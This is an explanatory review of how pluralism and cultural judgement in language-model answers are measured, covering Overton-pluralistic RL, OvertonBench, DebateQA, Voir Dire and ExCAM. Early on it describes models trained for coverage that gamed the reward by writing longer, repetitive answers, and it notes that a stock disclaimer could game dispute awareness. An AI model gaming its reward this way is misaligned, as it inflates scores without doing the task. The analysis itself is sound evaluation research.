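In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include several views without being asked. They started from a collection of everyday situations, each with several perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing near-duplicate perspectives and adding new ones where fewer than five remained, they had about 30,800 situations.

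The models first learned from 16,000 examples to list perspectives and then summarise them in prose. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward had three parts:

- up to 1.5 for coverage of the reference perspectives, with the full amount for 80% or more
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of listed perspectives that were distinct from each other
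- up to 0.2 for keeping to the format

A smaller model trained to recognise similar sentences matched the perspectives in the answer to those in the reference set. Each perspective in the answer could match only one reference perspective, so a vague sentence couldn't count several times.

The uniqueness reward prevented one way of gaming coverage. Without it, answers kept getting longer during training, and more of the perspectives repeated each other. Answer length stabilized when the reward was included, and coverage was slightly higher.

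But no part of the reward measures validity. The six-view answer about bullfighting would earn 1.2 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format, for a total of up to 1.7 out of 2.0, although nobody in the town holds half of its views. The answer with twenty views could earn the full 2.0 if they were all distinct. One published answer suggests that this is a real problem. Asked about playing video games when there is no work to do, a trained model gave ten perspectives, including two that few people would bring up, the right to privacy and the duty to contribute to society.

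On the researchers' own test questions, another model estimated how strongly each answer implied the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B averaged 27.3 out of 100 when prompted for multiple perspectives and 47.2 after training. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2 with a similar prompt. The trained model had an advantage because the test perspectives came from the same collection as its training data. The prompt for the other models also asked for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", which are angles for an essay rather than opinions people hold.

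### Changing the test to suit the method

OvertonBench is a fairer test, since its opinions come from people and the models had not trained on them. Fu and colleagues used it but changed the judge model's instructions. They argue that the original prompt often favours answers that take a single stance, because the judge has to decide whether the whole answer represents one person's view. They instead tell the judge to check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and not to mark it down merely for including others.

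| Model | Prompted for several views | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | not trained |

When the views came from people, training helped every model, but the prompted GPT-5.4 still scored highest. It had lost its lead on the researchers' own questions.

There is a good case for the new prompt. Sorensen and colleagues define an Overton-pluralistic answer by the views it contains, and their definition doesn't require a reader to feel that the whole answer represents their view. A bullfighting fan might give a balanced answer a 3 because most of it is about other people's opinions, even if it states the fan's view perfectly. Fu and colleagues also applied the new prompt to all the models in their comparison and described it as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the benchmark.

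The case against rewording the judge's instructions is that the original prompt was meant to predict something people had actually said. If readers feel less represented by answers with many views, a new prompt doesn't change how they feel. Nobody asked the 1,208 participants whether an answer contained at least one clear statement of their view, so their ratings can't confirm that the new judge is right. The researchers also switched to a smaller judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their prompt doesn't include the participant's ratings of other answers.

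The change in wording is justified for measuring whether views are included, but the scores don't measure whether people feel represented and can't be compared with the 0.35 to 0.42 in the original study. Reporting results under both prompts and asking a few hundred people the new question would make the test more convincing. If the trained models improved under both prompts, the wording would matter much less.

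### DebateQA: views taken from documents

An earlier benchmark, *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), took its reference views from web pages. The researchers collected 2,941 debatable questions and found three to five pages about each on domains they trusted, such as those of universities and governments. GPT-4 extracted the points of view from these pages and expanded each into a short explanation. Three people checked the results and removed 767 of them.

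The first measure, called perspective diversity, tests how much an answer helps a small language model predict the reference views. The small model reads the answer, and the researchers calculate its perplexity on the text of each view,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ)),

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text and *P*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each one. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, because an answer that already contains a view makes its text less surprising. The second measure, dispute awareness, uses a judge model to decide whether the answer acknowledges that the question is debatable.

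| Model | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity | Acknowledged the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 85.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 218 | 4.82 | 71.6% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 79.2% |

The ranking of these 2024 models is now only of historical interest, but the effect of length still matters. When Xu and colleagues asked for answers of equal length, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude narrowed, because much of GPT-4o's lead had come from writing more. Telling a model that the question was debatable and asking for detail also helped, lowering GPT-4o mini's perplexity from 3.91 to 2.09 on a sample of 200 questions.

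Perspective diversity agreed well with human judgement. Three people ranked 500 answers, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.82 with the measure, compared with 0.40 for a method that had GPT-4o count the viewpoints. An answer may still score higher for a view it dismisses, because rejecting the view in the same words as the reference text probably makes that text easier to predict.

Dispute awareness is easier to game, since a model could begin every answer with "People disagree about this." That would be a mistake on a question of fact, and DebateQA includes some questions that evidence could largely settle, such as whether birth order influences personality and how crop circles form. In the paper's illustration of the method, the points of view on crop circles include that extraterrestrials made them. Some people believe this, but an answer that presents it as being as reasonable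 as the other views is a worse answer. It therefore matters whether a "valid" view means one that people hold or one that they can defend.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes its reference views from natural discussions instead. It finds that once a user reveals a belief, models cover fewer of the claims people make. A user who mentions loving bullfights may therefore hear less about objections to them, even though OpenAI tells its models not to assume that users want agreement.

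### Book reviews: the closest test to interpretation

Most of these benchmarks concern politics and values. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) comes closer to the interpretation of cultural works by studying Goodreads reviews of 100 books. The reviews date from 2017 or earlier, so language models did not write them.

For each book, the researchers took 1,000 human reviews, split them into sentences, and grouped sentences with similar meanings into "aspects". They then described each review by the share of its sentences that fell under each aspect. A review with three sentences on the plot and one on the characters would be 75% plot and 25% characters. They sorted the reviews into five clusters with similar proportions and called each cluster a "perspective".

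Five models then wrote 100 reviews of each book, either with a plain prompt or with a different persona prompt for each review. The table shows the percentage of aspects and perspectives from the human reviews that appeared at least once in the models' reviews.

| Model | Aspects, plain | Aspects, personas | Perspectives, plain | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 65.5 | 35.9 | 50.4 |
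| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 97.9 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 69.1 | 38.4 | 44.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 |

A separate set of human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every aspect of a book that people mention, yet its reviews fell into fewer than two of the five perspectives on average. Perhaps each review touched on a similar mix of topics, so together they covered nearly all the aspects but differed little in emphasis. Rare aspects also appeared less often than in human reviews. The models' reviews were usually more positive than people's. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average sentiment was 0.03 in human reviews and 0.92 in GPT-4.1 mini's reviews with the plain prompt.

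This study groups readers into perspectives by which features of a book they write about, whatever their opinions of those features. Two readers who both write mainly about the ending may land in the same cluster even if one loved it and the other hated it. This fits the idea from hermeneutics that readers differ in which features of a work they consider, but it misses disagreements about the same feature. The two readings of Hughes's "Theme for English B" rest on the same lines, so this method might count them as one perspective. The researchers also chose to use five clusters for every book, even one that divides readers in only two ways. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) avoids predefined categories by comparing models' outputs with individual human responses.

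Majer and colleagues describe coverage across many reviews as Overton pluralism, but a user who asks for one review reads only one.

### Whose views are on the list

Each of these scores treats a collection of views as complete. OvertonBench's participants matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party, but with 60 people per question, a view that 1% of Americans hold has only a 45% chance of appearing (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Fu and colleagues trained on perspectives that a language model wrote, and they warn that these may lean towards the values of majority groups. DebateQA includes what GPT-4 found on a few institutional websites. The book study includes only people who post reviews in English of books with more than 1,500 reviews.

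A larger sample would help with views that are rare everywhere, but even a well-drawn sample can miss a culture's minorities. Ethnic Koreans, for example, make up only about 0.12% of China's population. If researchers asked 60 randomly chosen people in China whose dish kimchi is, they would have about a 7% chance of including even one ethnic Korean. A model could then get full coverage of "Chinese views" without mentioning Chinese citizens who make kimchi as part of their own heritage. A model that did mention them would score lower on validity, because that view would match nothing on the list.

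Little research measures whether an answer covers the views people hold. Wu and Bodhwani sorted the studies that met their criteria by the kind of pluralism they tested and the people they compared models with. They found four that tested Overton pluralism, all against a general population, and none that tested it by country or for a subgroup. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their scores apply to the American public and want to collect views elsewhere.

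Researchers could recruit more people from small groups, as pollsters do, and report coverage for each group separately. They could also ask people who might hold an unmatched view whether they do, instead of counting every such view as an error. Suppose one of the three unmatched views in the bullfighting answer was held by a minority in the town that the survey had missed. The answer would then include four of the town's six known views, raising coverage from 60% to 67%, and four of the answer's own six views would be matched, raising validity from 50% to 67%.

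## Voir Dire: model graders when American and Chinese raters disagree

A judge model's measured accuracy depends on whose ratings researchers compare it with, just as coverage scores depend on whose views they collected. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China see as fresh, reliable prepared meals. Suppose five Americans rate a picture of this food 2 out of 5 and five Chinese people rate it 4. The pooled average is 3, a rating nobody gave. With eight Americans and two Chinese raters, the average would be 2.4, and a judge model that answered 2 would look more accurate than one that answered 4. A reader who sees only a figure for "agreement with humans" can't tell that the standard is mostly American. In CARE, for example, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with human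 ratings, which shows that GPT-4o matched those particular raters.

Lee and colleagues compared six models with separate groups of American and Chinese raters. On Chinese images, the models came much closer to the Chinese ratings. Much of this is probably because the models rarely gave low ratings, so it is weak evidence that their ratings reflect Chinese tastes.

### Ten raters and 626 images

The Voir Dire benchmark is named after the questioning of potential jurors to uncover bias. It has 626 computer-generated images, half American and half mainland Chinese. Of these, 294 show food and drink, 128 show clothing and people, and 204 show buildings and symbols. The images come in pairs with the same subject and prompt, such as a celebratory meal in each country. Five American and five Chinese raters answered four questions about each image on five-point scales.

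| Question | American raters | Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| What is your answer to the prompt? | Agreement within the group (α): 0.86 | Agreement within the group (α): 0.74 |
| Is the image Chinese (−2) or American (+2)? | American images +1.61, Chinese images −1.51 | American images +1.70, Chinese images −1.68 |
| How subjective is the prompt? | 86% of items in the two most subjective categories | 88% of items in the two most subjective categories |
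| Would someone from the other culture understand the reasons for your answer? | Average 3.71 out of 5 | Average 2.96 out of 5 |

The groups answered the first question very differently, with ratings that had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. In answer to the second question, both groups firmly placed the images in the same culture, so they didn't disagree because one group failed to recognise what it was looking at. In answer to the third, both considered the prompts a matter of judgement, so it is unlikely that one group had its facts wrong.

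The correlation of −0.12 makes the two groups' tastes look slightly more opposed than they are. Among images of the same type, their ratings had a weak positive correlation, between 0.04 and 0.39. The overall correlation is negative because each group preferred images from its own culture. American raters rated American images 2.20 points higher on average than Chinese ones, while Chinese raters rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher. The two groups agreed a little about which Chinese dishes look better than others, but disagreed about how good Chinese dishes look in general.

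Lee and colleagues sorted the items by the two groups' ratings. Both groups gave 227 items a 4 or higher and 39 items a 2 or lower. The other 360 count as contested, though this label would include an item that both groups rated 3. But the groups did disagree on many of them. The Americans gave 213 items a 2 or lower, and the Chinese raters rated 174 of those above 2.

### Why a lenient grader can look Chinese

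The six models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout from American companies, and GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-3-VL-Flash from Chinese ones. Each rated every image under ten prompts, some with a persona and some without, in English and in Chinese. Only 6% to 16% of a model's ratings were 1s or 2s. Even on the 213 items that Americans had rated 2 or lower, the models gave ratings that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

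The next table shows how far the models' ratings were, on average, from each group's, and how far apart the two groups' ratings were.

| Images | Models and American raters | Models and Chinese raters | American and Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 | 2.16 |

An invented item shows how leniency alone could produce the second row. Americans rate a convenience-store meal 2, and Chinese raters rate it 4.

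| Model's rating | Distance from the American rating | Distance from the Chinese rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |

When American raters give an item a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4, a model that never scores below 3 can be equally far from both groups or closer to the Chinese raters, but it can't be closer to the Americans. Suppose a model has no cultural preference and agrees with each group half the time. If it used the whole scale, its scores would be split evenly between 2 and 4, and its average error would be 1 against either group. If it gives a 3 in place of every 2, its average error rises to 1.5 against the Americans and falls to 0.5 against the Chinese raters, so it seems to favor the Chinese raters although it still has no cultural preference.

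If Americans had rated the meal 4 and Chinese raters 2, the same model would have seemed closer to the American view. The results fit this pattern. The models' ratings were slightly closer to those of the American raters on American images, and across all 626 images, how much closer they were to one group was strongly correlated with how much more lenient that group was (0.72, ignoring the sign). The models also rated American images only 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, and a model that gave nearly everything a 4 would produce similar results.

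Lee and colleagues argue that, leniency aside, the models also default to one culture's norms. Every model's ratings correlated better with the Chinese ratings than with the American ones, and adding a point to every rating doesn't change a correlation. But a model that turns 1s and 2s into 3s also loses the differences between items that Americans rated low, which weakens its correlation with the American ratings in particular. So a cultural default is plausible but not well established. Asking the models which of two images looks better would be a cleaner test, because there would be no low ratings to avoid.

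The developer's country made little difference. On Chinese images, the American companies' models were off by 1.74 points against American raters and 1.00 against Chinese raters, while the Chinese companies' models were off by 1.92 and 0.88. Both groups of models were closer to the Chinese raters, so a laboratory would not have gotten American standards by choosing an American model.

### What personas and example ratings changed

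Persona prompts helped somewhat. When the persona matched the culture of the image, the average error against that culture's raters was 0.81, compared with 1.09 when it didn't match. But on items that Americans had rated 2 or lower, even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings to only 22% to 27%. On Chinese images, only Llama 4 Scout's ratings moved past the midpoint between the Chinese and American ratings, towards the American ones. The lowest average error for any model against the American ratings of these images, under any of the ten prompts, was 1.26.

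The researchers then showed each model five images with human ratings, one for every point on the scale. This should have shown the models that 1s and 2s were acceptable, but they gave no more low ratings on Chinese images, where the share was 12.7% without examples and between 10.9% and 12.7% with them. The share of 5s on those images rose by four to seven percentage points. The models' ratings moved further from those of the American raters, and it made little difference whether the example ratings came from Americans or Chinese people. Adding examples to an American persona reversed much of the persona's effect.

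Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge model's agreement with each group separately. This takes little extra work once the ratings exist, and it would have immediately exposed the problem with the convenience-store meal. They note that the same applies to groups defined by dialect, age or level of expertise.

### What the ten raters can't show

All ten raters were between 24 and 30, and the researchers recruited them through university-affiliated social media groups. They were also fluent in both cultures, as the second question required. This fluency probably narrowed the gap, since an American who had never seen a Chinese convenience store might have rated its food even lower.

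Generated images could have had odd features that affected the ratings, so the researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. The two groups' ratings were again almost uncorrelated (0.06), and the models again leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images. The lean was smaller, at 0.18 points compared with 0.44 for generated images of the same subjects.

The choice of items matters more. The researchers looked for images the groups might disagree about and dropped those they agreed on, such as a cup of instant noodles. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often Americans and Chinese people disagree, and a different selection could have reversed the models' lean. The models also rated pictures rather than other models' answers. Voir Dire doesn't test whether a model that rates food leniently is also lenient with essays about food, though that is reasonable to expect.

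It also doesn't test disagreement within a culture. The researchers wanted items on which people in one culture share an expectation, much as CARE covers only topics with a consensus, and the high agreement within each group partly reflects that choice. Five young Americans who agree with each other may still disagree with older Americans.

Other studies found less agreement. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities rate illustrated AI stories about everyday life with diabetes. Agreement ranged from 0.81 among Hausa raters to 0.33 among Xichangana raters in Mozambique. Raters can share an opinion even when their agreement statistic is low. The Xichangana raters gave nearly every story a poor score, averaging 24.5 out of 100, and differed mainly over which ones were worst.

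### Judge models are not always lenient

Ochieng and colleagues also had five judge models score the stories. The judges gave the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points more than the community's own raters did, but two of them scored Kikuyu stories, from central Kenya, 14 to 16 points too low. No judge was reliable for all five communities.

Leniency was more common in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, by Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026). Native speakers wrote questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and took points off models' answers for errors. Four of five judge models took off fewer points than the native speakers did, and all five did worse at grading cultural questions than linguistic ones. A lenient judge makes the models it grades look better than they are. But only one person graded each answer, so some of the gap may come from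 strict human graders.

Model judges can also be too strict. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two models judged whether answers followed a documented cultural norm. They agreed with human raters about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the models were usually stricter. Having a written norm to apply may explain the difference from Voir Dire, where the models had only a prompt and a picture. The same model's strictness can also vary by task. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

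*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that judge models tend to favour longer answers, their own answers and answers in a particular position, such as first. They also tend to avoid both ends of a scale. On opinion questions, such a judge would give similar marks to an answer that describes a divided country's opinions fairly and one that leaves out half of them. These biases vary with the judge, the task and the culture, so no single correction will fix them.

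### Three raters and 1,448 answers in an Arab context

Human raters disagreed more in *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), which introduced a filter for Arabic and English chatbots. *FanarGuard* used questions on subjects such as marriage, blasphemy and the role of religious leaders, mostly from a chatbot whose users had complained about its answers. Two raters in Egypt and one in Sudan scored 1,448 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 for how well the answers fitted Arab culture. The raters' intraclass correlation was 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. Four judge models agreed less with the average human score, at 0.21 to 0.52.

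The researchers examined the 17 answers on which the raters differed most. Only four concerned debatable topics, such as criticism of religion. Four contained invented people or rules, and three answered factual questions on sensitive subjects, such as the rights of gay people in Western countries. In one, the model had confused "Israel" with "Islam". The researchers attributed the other five to rating mistakes because they found no better explanation, though asking the raters might have provided one.

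Most of the sharpest disagreements were therefore not about values, but the far more numerous smaller differences could have other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreement in general preference data to vague tasks and matters of style. A researcher who finds low agreement on an opinion question should look for a badly worded question or a false answer before concluding that the culture is divided.

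*FanarGuard* says in its abstract that its filter agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other. This is true of the average error, which was 0.79 points for the best version of the filter and 0.80 for the human raters, but the filter's intraclass correlation was only 0.54. The comparison also slightly favours the filter, because Fatehkia and colleagues compared it with the average of all three raters, but compared each rater with the average of the other two. One person's odd rating affects an average of three less than an average of two.

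*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of comparison using ratings of software. It compares each person with the pooled rating of the others, and the judge model with a similar pool. The best judge models from three earlier studies scored below the human raters overall on this test. One judge seemed to do better than people on disputed summaries of code, but a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage, which came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed. This test would be worth repeating on cultural questions.

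FanarGuard would also be a poor judge of pluralism, because its purpose is to enforce a norm. The researchers instructed the judge models that produced its training scores to give 3 out of 5 to an answer that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms". An Overton-pluralistic answer about blasphemy laws could get that score even if it accurately described what Arabs think. When the judges differed, the researchers used the lowest score, so one strict judge could determine the result.

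Fatehkia and colleagues open with the question "Is it OK to eat frog meat?" and treat a plain yes as a conflict with Arab dietary norms. Most schools of Islamic law do forbid frog meat, but the Maliki school, which is widespread in North Africa and Sudan, has generally allowed it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to model differences between Arab communities. A company may reasonably want a cautious filter for its chatbot, but the filter's scores shouldn't be used to measure Arab opinion.

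### Grading by listing cultural errors

Another approach is to have a model list an answer's cultural errors instead of giving it an overall mark. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained models to do this. For each error, the model marks the passage, names the type of error, explains it and calls it minor or major. The score is the sum

*s* = Σ sevᵢ,

where sevᵢ is −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. An answer with two minor errors and one major error gets −7. An answer without errors gets a small positive score for the model's confidence in its report.

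On a test set in which about half the examples contained errors, ExCAM correctly identified whether an example had an error about 80% of the time. Its better version caught 72% of the faulty examples and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones. Its warnings would be less reliable if errors were rarer. If 100 of 1,000 answers had an error, it would flag 72 faulty answers and 117 sound ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

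Two of the paper's examples show where the method works and where it doesn't. A text claiming that no Germans like schnitzel contains an error whatever the reader thinks of schnitzel. In the other example, a model answering a survey question as a typical Malaysian chooses "Not well at all", which ExCAM counts as an error because the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well". That is fair if the task is to name the most common answer. But some Malaysians presumably did choose "Not well at all", and in ExCAM's training data a wrong option of this kind counts as a major error by default. Leiter and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overvalue a country's most common opinion.

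They also acknowledge that the severity of an error depends on the reader. When people checked errors that a language model had written for the training data, a majority agreed with the label "major" in 96% of cases and with "minor" in only 51%. Since a major error lowers the score five times as much as a minor one, two reasonable readers could give the same answer very different scores.

Missing context is especially hard for judge models to spot. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 answers. One story used the scent of jasmine to make a city seem pleasant, although many Indonesians associate that scent with funerals. The best judge model found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture but only 19% to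 31% of cases missing essential context. The benchmark includes only errors that every human checker accepted, so it doesn't measure how judges handle debatable ones.

A grader might want to assess several things in an answer to "Is bullfighting art?", and an error list suits some of them much better than others.

| Part of the answer | Can an error list grade it? |
|---|---|
| A fact, such as what Law 18/2013 protects | Yes, by checking the law |
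| A claim about opinion, such as "all Spaniards love bullfighting" | Yes, with a good survey |
| A description of how fans see a bullfight | Partly, if fans help to decide what counts as an error |
| A missing view | Only with a separate list of views, because there is no passage to mark |
| The space given to each view | Only after someone has decided what share each view should get |
| An interpretation, such as bullfighting as ritual sacrifice | Its evidence, but not whether it is the right reading |
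| A verdict, such as "it is art" | No, although the facts behind it can be wrong |

Like a validity score, an error list also rewards answers that say little, because an answer that describes six views has six chances to lose points. It should therefore be used with a measure of coverage.

The method could still help with a verdict if it were applied only to the supporting claims. If a model writes that bullfighting is art because Lorca admired it and every Spaniard agrees with him, the list should include "every Spaniard agrees" but not "bullfighting is art".
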